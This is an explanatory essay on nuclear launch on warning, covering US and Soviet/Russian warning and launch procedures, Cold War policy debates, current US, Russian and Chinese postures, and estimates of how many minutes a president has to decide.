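# Launch on warning, short decision times and the pressure to automate nuclear decisions

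## Missile warning and the order to launch: the background

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready for this, and together they hold nearly all the nuclear weapons that crews could fire within fifteen minutes of an order. The practice exists because a ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly from one country to the other, and missiles at known locations risk being destroyed on the ground if they aren't launched within that time. In the same half hour, sensors must detect the attack, officers must judge whether it is real, a leader must choose a response, and an order must reach the crews. Machines can do such work faster than people, which is why the idea of automating parts of it keeps returning.

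### Silos, submarines and bombers

The United States can deliver long-range nuclear weapons in three ways. About 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles stand in underground silos in the middle of the country. Submarines carry ballistic missiles that they can launch from under water. Bombers carry nuclear bombs and cruise missiles, and would need hours to reach their targets.

When an attack is on its way, a commander has very different options for bombers, submarines and missiles in silos. A bomber can take off to escape, wait in the air and land again with its weapons. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon and later declassified, describes the "positive control" system that the US bomber command set up in the 1950s. Crews could set off towards their targets but would turn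 back unless they received a second order to go on. A submarine on patrol does not need to flee, because no adversary can reliably find it. It can wait months for orders (Blair, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, 2018). A silo cannot move, and adversaries know where it is. Once a ballistic missile has left a silo or submarine, nobody can call it back or disarm it in flight (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025).

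*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, gives three conditions under which a state might want to fire a weapon simply to avoid losing it. The state must have warning that the weapon is under threat, have no way of moving it to safety, and still be able to get an order to the crew in time. A silo missile meets all three conditions. A submarine at sea is unlikely to meet the first. A bomber can be moved to safety if there is enough notice, but there might not be on an ordinary day, when no bombers are on alert.

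Even then, the pressure depends on the size of the attack. If a few warheads were heading for a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain. The pressure is greatest in a massive strike on the whole missile force. Chambers and colleagues consider such a strike extremely unlikely, and in 2019 they judged that only Russia had enough weapons to attempt one.

Russia also puts some of its long-range missiles on road vehicles, which can disperse and hide. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes mobile launchers and submerged submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack.

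### From the satellite to the launch crew

If Russia fired a large number of missiles at the United States, the first sign would be the heat of their exhaust, detected by the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of US Space Force satellites in high orbits. (Its predecessor, the Defense Support Program, ran from 1970 until September 2026, when the Space Force retired the final two satellites, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).) An infrared sensor can show that a large rocket has taken off, from where, and roughly which way it is heading, but not what it carries. The signal ends when the engines burn out.

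After a satellite detects a launch, radar tracks the missile. Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, send out radio waves and receive the echoes from objects in flight. The echoes give each object's position and speed, which computers use to work out where it came from and where it will land. A radar can't detect a missile until it climbs into view, at a range of up to about 3,000 miles, so the radar's report arrives some minutes after the satellite's.

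The two-sensor rule is officially called "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes it as drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. The sources differ because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading on a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment. According to Chambers and colleagues, a signal has to pass this test before the assessors treat it as a viable threat. The rule binds the officers who assess an attack but not the president. Knight-Boyle notes that a president short of time could order a launch before the radars have detected anything.

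Ground stations send the satellite data at once to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces from Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty crews at NORAD and STRATCOM consider the sensor data alongside any intelligence they have and the state of world affairs, since an attack is harder to believe in a time of calm than in the middle of a war. They then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.

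If confidence in the warning is high enough, officers open an emergency conference over secure lines. Specialists normally join first, then the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer), and finally the president. Many of these calls never reach the president, sometimes because the participants conclude that the warning was false. A report of hundreds of missiles would skip most of these steps. Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, key advisers often could not be reached in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of STRATCOM were on the line.

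The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries these options, a simplified menu of prepared strike plans, in a briefcase called the "football". The president may pick a plan, ask for a new one, or do nothing and wait. STRATCOM can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but in a crisis it would not have time to design one with hundreds.

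To order a strike, the president gives the Pentagon centre a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock anything, although popular accounts often wrongly call it the launch code. The centre checks the code and turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the weapons.

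In an underground launch centre, two officers take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. They enter the number of the plan, unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their keys together. Five crews share control of fifty missiles, and any two crews can launch all of them, even if the six officers in the other three crews refuse. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. If an attack knocked out the underground centres, a command aircraft could launch the silo missiles from the air.

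### Who decides and who advises

Only the president may order the use of US nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote this principle down in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in a report to Congress in 2024. Everyone else in the conference advises. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The service cites a 2021 memorandum from General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. The defense secretary cannot veto the order and does not confirm it.

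Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal, but a warning of attack leaves little time to consult.

The authority to use nuclear weapons was once less centralized. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan made wide use of pre-delegation, giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The United States rolled this back at the end of the Cold War.

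Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, drew on a comparison of all nine nuclear-armed states and found Russia and France closest to the American model, in which one elected president decides. Many nuclear states, though not the United States, also give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff, but the details are often unclear. Russia also has Perimetr, a Soviet-era system meant to get a launch order through even if an attack has killed the leadership. Writers often confuse it with the "Dead Hand", a Soviet idea for fully automatic retaliation that, according to Lewis and Tertrais, never went into service. Perimetr does nothing until someone switches it on, and even then a person still takes part in the decision.

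### Before the attack, on warning of it, or after it

A state that fears a nuclear attack can strike at one of three moments. It can strike first and try to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground. It can launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles are in the air. Or it can ride out the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive.

The longer a leader waits to launch, the better the evidence of an attack, but the smaller the force available to launch. A leader who strikes first has only strategic warning, meaning intelligence that the enemy is preparing to attack. A leader who launches on warning has tactical warning, meaning sensor evidence that the attack has begun. A leader who rides out the attack before responding has the evidence of the explosions themselves.

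The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It keeps the ability to launch on warning but says it does not depend on it. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on "launch under attack", because US forces can withstand a first strike. The term is often a synonym for launch on warning, though some writers reserve it for cases with stronger confirmation of an attack.

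Even if the submarines would survive an attack, there are two reasons to keep the option of launching on warning: deterrence and the fear of decapitation. Chambers and colleagues argue that an attacker who cannot count on destroying the silo missiles on the ground has less reason to try. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. A surviving submarine is little use if no valid order reaches it, so a president who thought the command system fragile might want to give the order while it still worked. That pressure would exist even in a country with no silos. Decapitation is still a concern today, and the planned US missile shield is supposed to guard against it, as the headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) indicates.

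### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term "always/never dilemma" for the problem of ensuring that nuclear weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Many safeguards serve the "never" requirement. The two-person rule, for example, requires at least two people to act together at certain steps. Lewis and Tertrais explain the rule by distinguishing legal authority from physical ability. The president has the authority to order a launch but can't fire a missile alone, and the crews can fire one only by acting together. Such safeguards might also stop a launch that the president had properly ordered, for example if a code is lost or an officer is missing. Backup command aircraft, pre-delegation and Perimetr mainly serve the "always" requirement.

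Launch on warning also makes it more likely that a proper order will be carried out in full, because the silo missiles can leave before the warheads arrive and the president can give the order while still alive and connected to the forces. The drawback is that the order rests on sensor reports, and warning systems have produced false alarms. Locks, codes and two-person rules don't protect against that mistake, because the order would be genuine. Strictly, it would not breach "never", since the right person gave it, but it would start the war that "never" is meant to prevent. The size of this risk is disputed. Blair called the risk of a mistaken launch significant. Chambers and colleagues put the chance of a massive launch against no real threat as extremely low, and they point out that a president is always free to wait. If the warning is real, though, the country may lose its silo missiles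 by waiting.

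## Launch on warning and how the superpowers came to it

### What the terms mean

During the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff treated launch on warning and launch under attack as the same thing. Their dictionary of military terms defined launch under attack as a launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact". Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, distinguished the two. Commanders with pre-delegated authority had to wait for confirmation of the attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction, and SAC called this delayed response launch under attack. Blair explained the distinction to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that gets secret US records declassified and has published most of the documents behind this history.

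Officials never settled what counted as confirmation. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a common reading under which nobody had authority to launch until sensors had detected a nuclear explosion. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a study for Congress on protecting intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), gives that reading and a looser one requiring only high confidence that a massive attack is under way. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a president would be acting on an explosion or on a sensor report.

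A state needs missiles on high alert to launch on warning, but it can keep them on high alert and still intend to ride out an attack. The US Air Force began putting the solid-fuelled Minuteman missile into silos in October 1962. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that the first twenty, once on normal alert, could all be launched within thirty seconds. Earlier liquid-fuelled missiles needed up to fifteen minutes.

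Pre-emption means firing first because intelligence suggests that the enemy is about to fire. The first integrated US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, contained both pre-emptive and retaliatory options. In September 1963 President Kennedy heard an estimate that the Soviet reply to an American first strike would kill 30 million Americans. He said pre-emption was "not possible for us", but the planners kept the option. In Russia, officials argued about pre-emption as late as 2010. According to War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, advocates of pre-emption wanted it as an answer to fast American conventional missiles, while opponents such as General Viktor Esin did not find it credible in that role.

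Arguments about launch on warning also tend to mix up what a state could do, what its war plan provides for, and what its leaders rely on. A state has the capability if its sensors, alert missiles and communications are together fast enough to launch before the attack arrives. It has the option if its war plan includes a prepared strike with assigned targets, which a president may choose or ignore. It relies on launch on warning if its retaliation would fail unless the missiles left in time. President Carter made these distinctions in Presidential Directive 59, his 1980 directive on nuclear strategy. Burr (2020) recounts in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that Carter declined to make launch on warning US "policy" but ordered "pre-planned options" for it.

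### Wiesner, McNamara and the first doubts

The idea of launching on warning is older than the equipment for doing it. In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, sorted the possible cases, including one in which sensors had detected a Soviet attack that had not yet arrived. Fearey thought "there might be time" in that case for London and Washington to discuss whether the warning was accurate before they launched.

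On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, briefed Eisenhower on missile warning. Wiesner said that infrared sensors able to detect Soviet missile launches could give the United States time to ready its own missiles, so that they could be "fired before they are destroyed". The Air Force was already developing a satellite called MIDAS for this, but the science advisers doubted it would work and preferred to put the sensor on a high-flying aircraft.

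A year later the planning staff of the National Security Council raised an objection that has lasted. The planners found it "questionable" that the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's signal alone. They also doubted that the radars then under construction, or the systems to follow, could provide early warning with high confidence. They asked for a reliable bomb alarm, a network that would report actual explosions. In later terms, they wanted launch under attack in its strict sense.

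In November 1961 Senator John Stennis asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, whether the fifteen minutes of notice that the new radars would provide was enough to assess a warning, decide and launch. McNamara answered that it was, and wrote that in that time the United States could launch all the bombers on alert, all its Atlas E missiles and a third of its Atlas D missiles. Burr wonders whether this was feasible, since crews could not launch the cumbersome Atlas quickly unless it was already fuelled and on alert.

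McNamara did not want to use launch on warning. One witness later recalled that he was "furious" when General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, defended MIDAS because it would make launch on warning possible. McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning while Kennedy was president and he was defense secretary, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The story rests on this recollection alone, but it fits what McNamara did. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS because it cost too much and duplicated other systems, and because harder silos made early warning less important. Instead of relying on a fast launch, he wanted enough missiles that plenty would survive an attack. He eventually decided that 1,000 Minutemen were enough.

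The Air Force had another reason to want speed. By 1964 the Minuteman's main targets were some 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and similar places. Planners called them "time-urgent" because the weapons there would threaten the United States and its allies until American missiles destroyed them. A missile that waited out a Soviet attack would arrive too late to destroy those weapons before they were used, even if it survived. The National Security Archive therefore treats launch on warning as a logical consequence of the war plans, which would mean that protecting the silos was only part of its appeal.

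### From "fire on warning" to Nitze's objection

In 1968 SAC's planners studied a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would fire missiles that exploded above the Minuteman fields to keep the American missiles from flying out. The planners concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer but called it "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have reduced presidential control. They thought the political objections might weaken once warning systems improved and national command procedures were "more streamlined". A quick launch would also require changes to the safety rules and the crews' checklists.

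In 1969 senators who opposed missile defences, among them Albert Gore Sr., also suggested launch on warning as an alternative way to protect the Minuteman force. The Nixon White House wanted the suggestion dropped. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, called it "dangerous and irresponsible" in notes for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, because the existing sensors produced so many false reports. Lynn also noted that the coming satellites might produce only one false alarm a year, which explains why some people thought the idea could work.

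American and Soviet officials then discussed launch on warning with each other. Georgy Arbatov, the director of a Soviet institute on the United States, told one of Kissinger's aides in 1969 that there was little to worry about, since each side would fire all its silo-based missiles once it had warning of an attack. In April 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said something similar. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should plan to fire on "possibly fallible" signals. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer in the talks, resented the question and told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer.

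Paul Nitze, another member of the US delegation and a hawk on most questions, worried that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles and so threaten the Minuteman silos. In October 1970 he saw three possible responses: acquiring a first-strike capability, adopting launch on warning, or giving up land-based missiles and relying entirely on those at sea. Nitze said launch on warning had always been contrary to US policy and would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". He nevertheless thought the United States might "be forced" into it if Minuteman looked vulnerable even in theory.

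Blair, who served in a Minuteman launch centre from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times, in the years when the first warning satellites became operational. His account and Nitze's statement about policy can both be accurate, because the United States was acquiring the capability and training crews to use it before any president had declared that it would.

### The case for the option

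Supporters of a launch-on-warning capability argued, as its defenders still do, that an attacker has less reason to strike silos that may be empty when the warheads arrive. An American president might decide to wait, but the attacker could not count on it.

Frank Perez, an intelligence analyst at the State Department, set out the case for launch on warning in January 1971, though he noted that he was "not advocating" its adoption. He expected the Soviet Union to see that the Minuteman missiles could get "off the ground in time" and conclude that a first strike would bring "intolerable damage" in return. Perez also thought that good warning would give a president an alternative to riding out the attack. He proposed firing only 200 to 300 Minutemen, at military targets away from cities, so that the Soviet Union would still have a reason to spare American cities. The National Security Archive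 finds him too optimistic about how quickly the new radars could provide usable information, and doubts that a strike with 250 missiles would have kept the war limited.

Harold Brown, a physicist and former Air Force secretary who was on the arms-control delegation, wrote to Kissinger in May 1971 that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on Minuteman "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. But he did not regard launch on warning as a "sure tactic", and he did not necessarily support it as a doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, who reviewed the letter for Kissinger, doubted even this qualified argument. He thought the capability might encourage one side or the other to act too soon in a crisis.

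Others concluded that the United States should have the capability but say little about it. Carl Builder and two colleagues at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, recommended in 1975 that the country develop the means to launch during an attack, so that no adversary "would dare assume" it could not. They opposed announcing the policy and did not think the survival of the land-based missiles important enough to justify depending on it. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms-control agency, called a launch-on-warning posture "accident prone". Kissinger and the senior Pentagon officials were more interested in keeping Moscow unsure of what the United States would do. Brent Scowcroft, by then the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" to the Soviets.

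Secrecy can undermine deterrence, however, because an adversary has to believe the capability exists. To demonstrate it, the Air Force proposed launching a Minuteman from California in response to a signal from a warning satellite. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, cancelled the plan, perhaps because it was too controversial.

The argument was public by the end of the decade. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, wrote in the winter 1979/80 issue of *International Security* about launch under attack as a remedy for Minuteman's vulnerability, and he too thought it would strengthen deterrence. Medalia drew on Garwin and others to list what a credible capability would require besides sensors and radios. Someone would have to decide in advance how many missiles to launch in response to an attack of a given size, and at which targets. They would also have to decide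 whether the warheads should leave irrevocably armed or in a state that let commanders arm or disarm them in flight.

Medalia also listed other arguments made by advocates of launch on warning. They said the necessary improvements would cost a few billion dollars, against tens of billions for new ways of basing missiles, and would not violate any arms-control agreement. A large co-ordinated strike would be harder for Soviet missile defences to stop than a ragged one by the missiles that survived an attack. Assigning more targets to the land-based missiles and bombers would let the president hold more submarine missiles in reserve for bargaining. Advocates also responded to the concern that the Soviet Union might see an American ability to launch on warning as preparation for a first strike. They argued that a state that can launch its missiles in time has no need to strike first.

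The critics in Medalia's study replied that an attacker would blind the sensors first, so the president would have to act on inconclusive evidence or not at all. The president also might not know in time which targets the Soviet Union had spared, and therefore which to spare in return. Worst of all, they argued, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to adopt the same posture, which would expose the United States to errors in Soviet warning systems as well as its own.

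The deterrence case for launch on warning is strongest if one considers only the silos. Nobody disputed that a missile is a poorer target if it might be launched before the attack arrives. It was less clear how much this added to deterrence, because the Soviet Union also had to reckon with submarines. Kissinger himself listed submarine missiles and bombers among the available responses when he explained in 1975 why an attack on Minuteman would be so hard to carry out. The RAND analysts favoured having the capability to launch on warning but did not think the added deterrence justified relying on it.

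### Into the war plan

In June 1978 Pentagon analysts gave Brown, now Carter's defense secretary, a study of ways to modernize the land-based missiles, which included a paper on launch under attack. The analysts thought that such a capability, if credible, would create "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders and might therefore strengthen deterrence. But they rejected it as a way to keep the missile force effective once deterrence had failed. It would require the president and every potential successor to understand the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If the president was out of reach, authority would have to pass within moments to someone who was alive and had been briefed. The analysts accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

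A separate review of nuclear targeting, led by defense official Leon Sloss, repeated the objections about accidental war and about pushing the president into a "use or lose" choice. It still recommended a launch-under-attack option, in which Minutemen alone would strike a broad set of military and command targets with as few civilian deaths as possible. In the plan that followed, Pentagon officials described launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and as no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. They expected to have the option ready in 1981 or 1982.

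A SAC study from December 1979 shows that a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles became part of the war plan on 1 October of that year. The plan's definition of the option remains secret. Burr infers from the Joint Chiefs' dictionary entry, which ends at "first impact", that the option did not require confirmation of an explosion.

Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, who worked on the White House national security staff, called the new option "unwise" and gave three reasons.

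- The warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the American missiles had begun.
- Nobody had thought much about the targets. The missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and some conventional military sites, and might provoke a major Soviet response.
- If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the blast and radiation from the first wave would destroy many of the American warheads in the second.

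Odom wanted Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to ask Brown to withdraw the option. The memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. A few weeks later, on 9 November 1979, the North American warning command received a false report of a Soviet attack, which other sensors contradicted. The episode only partly supports Odom's first objection, because some of the equipment he distrusted helped expose the error.

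His second objection is harder to answer. Sloss's review had called for a broad set of targets, but the planners had aimed at silos that would be empty. This was part of a pattern Burr describes, in which the officers in Nebraska who wrote the war plan followed presidential guidance loosely in these years, and civilian officials did not find out until well into the 1980s. On launch on warning and launch under attack, the planners believed that civilians did not need to know how they would preserve the capability. During the 1980s they also expanded the option beyond its original purpose of saving missiles in silos, adding bombers and submarine missiles. Brown had accepted SAC's argument that Minutemen alone could not meet the plan's objectives.

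The plan contained options that the command system might not have been able to carry out. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts tested the system against several scenarios and judged the probability of "assured execution" to be "extremely low", whether the attack came as a surprise or the forces were on full alert. The Reagan administration responded by spending heavily on command and communications.

A directive that President Reagan signed in October 1981 made ambiguity official policy. The United States was not "to rely on" launching its forces irrevocably on a warning, but bombers were to be ready to take off on warning because their crews could turn back. The National Security Archive notes that the directive's wording did not rule out the launch-under-attack option already in the war plan. The United States also had to leave Soviet planners "with strong uncertainty as to how we might actually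 respond". Brown and Kissinger had asked for almost exactly this ten and six years earlier, a real capability without a promise either to use it or not to use it.

### The disputed Soviet case

During the Carter administration, State Department intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a "fast reaction" launch capability. Brzezinski told Carter that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force might be ready to launch in about three minutes, even in ordinary times. Earlier estimates had credited only a small part of the force with that readiness, which required the guidance gyroscopes to spin constantly. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, confirmed the launch time from Soviet papers but thinks the constantly spinning gyroscopes may have come only in the early 1980s. His figures are for a missile that has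 just survived a nearby nuclear strike, which pauses for 90 seconds and then goes through a 60-second launch cycle. A three-minute launch time is therefore consistent with a policy of launching on warning or of firing back while an attack is still under way.

Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet, and later Russian, strategy once Soviet warning systems had improved. Arbatov's and Semenov's remarks support this view, unless they were meant only to unsettle the Americans. Sonnenfeldt, the aide who heard Arbatov, doubted that they described existing doctrine.

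Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. He relies mainly on Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades on the Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry. In a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig published Khromov's handwritten corrections to a book on Soviet forces. Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike, one of which Western writers had been mistranslating.

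| Soviet term | When the launch order goes out | Closest American term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | After a warning, before any warhead lands | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first warheads explode, while others are still on the way | Launch under attack, in the strict sense |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Riding out an attack |

Many Western texts translate the middle term as "launch on warning." But according to Khromov, the order for that strike could go out "only after first nuclear explosions" on Soviet territory. The minutes between the alarm and the first impact were for preparing it.

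*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime the launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would connect the political and military leaders, who could then send a "preliminary command". This command made a launch possible without ordering one, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decline, for instance if a single missile looked like an accident. If the leaders were dead by then, a reserve command post could take over under set conditions, with the help of the Perimetr system.

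Podvig gives several reasons for this design. A government commission examined nuclear strategy in the late 1960s, during a quarrel between missile designers that insiders called the "small civil war". It considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far forward of its borders, so its leaders would have had hardly any time between a radar report and the first impact, and satellites added little time. Finally, the Soviet Union did not need to save every missile. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

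In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards firing back during an attack. Engineers hardened the missiles, their electronics and their silos so that a crew could launch while warheads were exploding on neighbouring silos. The R-36M2, a heavy missile that NATO called the SS-18, had a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier. The Soviet Union would have had much less reason to pay for it if it had planned to launch before the first impact.

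Other Soviet insiders gave a different account. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with retired Soviet officials. One of them, a missile specialist named Surikov, said in an interview the Archive also published that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption. He said the leaders who knew their own systems best did not believe those systems could survive an attack and respond. He described the "retaliatory-meeting" strike, a literal translation of *otvetno-vstrechnyy*, as a much less attractive fallback. Podvig, by contrast, says the Soviet Union never had a realistic ability to strike first and that its planners dropped the idea once they studied it.

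Surikov and Khromov contradict each other on pre-emption, but neither presents launch on warning as the preferred plan. Podvig's account is more useful evidence on procedure because it specifies who had to do what, and in what order. However, it depends heavily on the memories of a few insiders, and few documents on Soviet strategy are available. Podvig also accepts part of Blair's claim, that the system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone, though he thinks Soviet leaders would have found that extremely risky. The evidence that the system had this capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone relied on it.

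### Declared positions in 2025 and 2026

The American position has changed little since Reagan. In 1997 Robert Bell, of President Clinton's National Security Council staff, went further than Reagan and said that US policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating". As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". As president, Barack Obama asked for a smaller role for launch under attack in planning. Both men left the missiles on alert. The Biden administration similarly said in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

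Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning, among other uses of nuclear weapons. The 2020 version, as Podvig quotes it, reserves the right to use them on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. In November 2024 the government extended this condition to aircraft by adding reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". President Vladimir Putin had spoken of something similar in October 2018, a counter-strike after Russia's warning system had detected an attack.

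Podvig agrees that the text clearly allows a launch on sensor data alone. He doubts that this is the preferred response, because a public threat can be meant only to make an attacker less certain, and because the geography that shaped the Soviet system has not changed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general of the Russian missile forces, wrote in a 2015 article for the Carnegie Moscow Center that there was "absolutely no reason" to think either country had discarded any of its Cold War options, including launch on warning. The two views are compatible, since a government can keep and advertise an option while its officers expect to wait for the first explosion.

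China's posture is changing the most, although nearly all the official evidence comes from Washington. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon says that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike". California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes a passage in which the Pentagon compares this to launch on warning and describes it as a counterstrike launched before an enemy's first strike can detonate. That description matches the Joint Chiefs' old definition. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the capability, and training for it, through the rest of the decade.

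China's warning satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the report's figures in The Washington Times (2025). In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession, which the Pentagon interprets as practice for emptying silos quickly. China has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which the report describes as "very likely intended to support" the counterstrike (Breaking Defense, *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable*, 2025). These are good grounds for believing that China is building a launch-on-warning capability, but much weaker grounds for judging when a Chinese leader would use it or whether Chinese plans depend on it.

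When reporters asked about China's loaded silos, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not discuss the details and accused the United States of looking for a "pretext" to upgrade its own nuclear forces, The Edge Singapore reported. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential Chinese military text, implied in its 2013, 2015 and 2017 editions that launch on warning would be consistent with that promise, since the enemy would already have fired.

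## How many minutes a leader has, and what shortens them

Decision time is what remains of an incoming missile's flight once everything else has taken its share:

*decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − conference − sending the order − launch and escape*

"Launch and escape" covers the crews' work and the missile's first minutes in the air, because a nuclear explosion near the silo can still destroy a missile that has just left it. Published estimates of the time this leaves an American president to decide range from two to twelve minutes, although they are all based on the same half-hour flight.

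### A missile from Russia

The missile's flight time is the least disputed figure. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), an aerospace company's study for the US arms control agency, gave a flight time of at least thirty minutes for Soviet ICBMs aimed at the Minuteman silos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, put it at about thirty. Physics largely determines this figure, since a warhead on the lowest-energy path takes some 32 minutes to cover 6,200 miles.

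Detection used to take up half of that time. The first missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which McNamara declared sufficient in 1961. The National Security Archive, discussing a 1960 White House planning paper, considers fifteen minutes "hardly enough time" to assess, decide and send the order. McNamara's claim is easier to believe for bombers than for missiles, because a bomber could take off before anyone had made a final decision.

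Satellites restored most of the lost warning time. McDonnell Douglas expected them to provide nearly thirty minutes of warning. The alarm still takes a few minutes to reach a command centre. The Pentagon says China's warning satellites can alert one three to four minutes after a launch, and American satellites are unlikely to be slower.

Few public figures exist for how long it takes to assess a warning. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a warning sergeant who has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and report it. Because the sergeant is fictional, the number is at best an informed guess, and it leaves out the time senior officers then need to agree on what the report means.

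The length of the conference is the hardest to predict. Blair wrote that the head of Strategic Command might have to brief the president in as little as thirty seconds. McDonnell Douglas warned that after a surprise attack, just assembling the leaders and working out who was in charge "could consume hours".

Blair allowed a couple of minutes for the Pentagon to prepare and send the order, and McDonnell Douglas allowed four. Hardly any of this time is spent on transmission. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, explained why in *Command, Control, and Communications*, a chapter of its 1981 study of how to base the MX missile. An order that picks a plan from a prepared list can be extremely short. Twenty bits (ones or zeros) can encode more than a million different messages, and even a 150-character order would take only about three seconds on an old teletype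 line. An order for an unplanned strike would be much longer and need a faster link, which is one reason a hurried president would probably choose from the prepared list.

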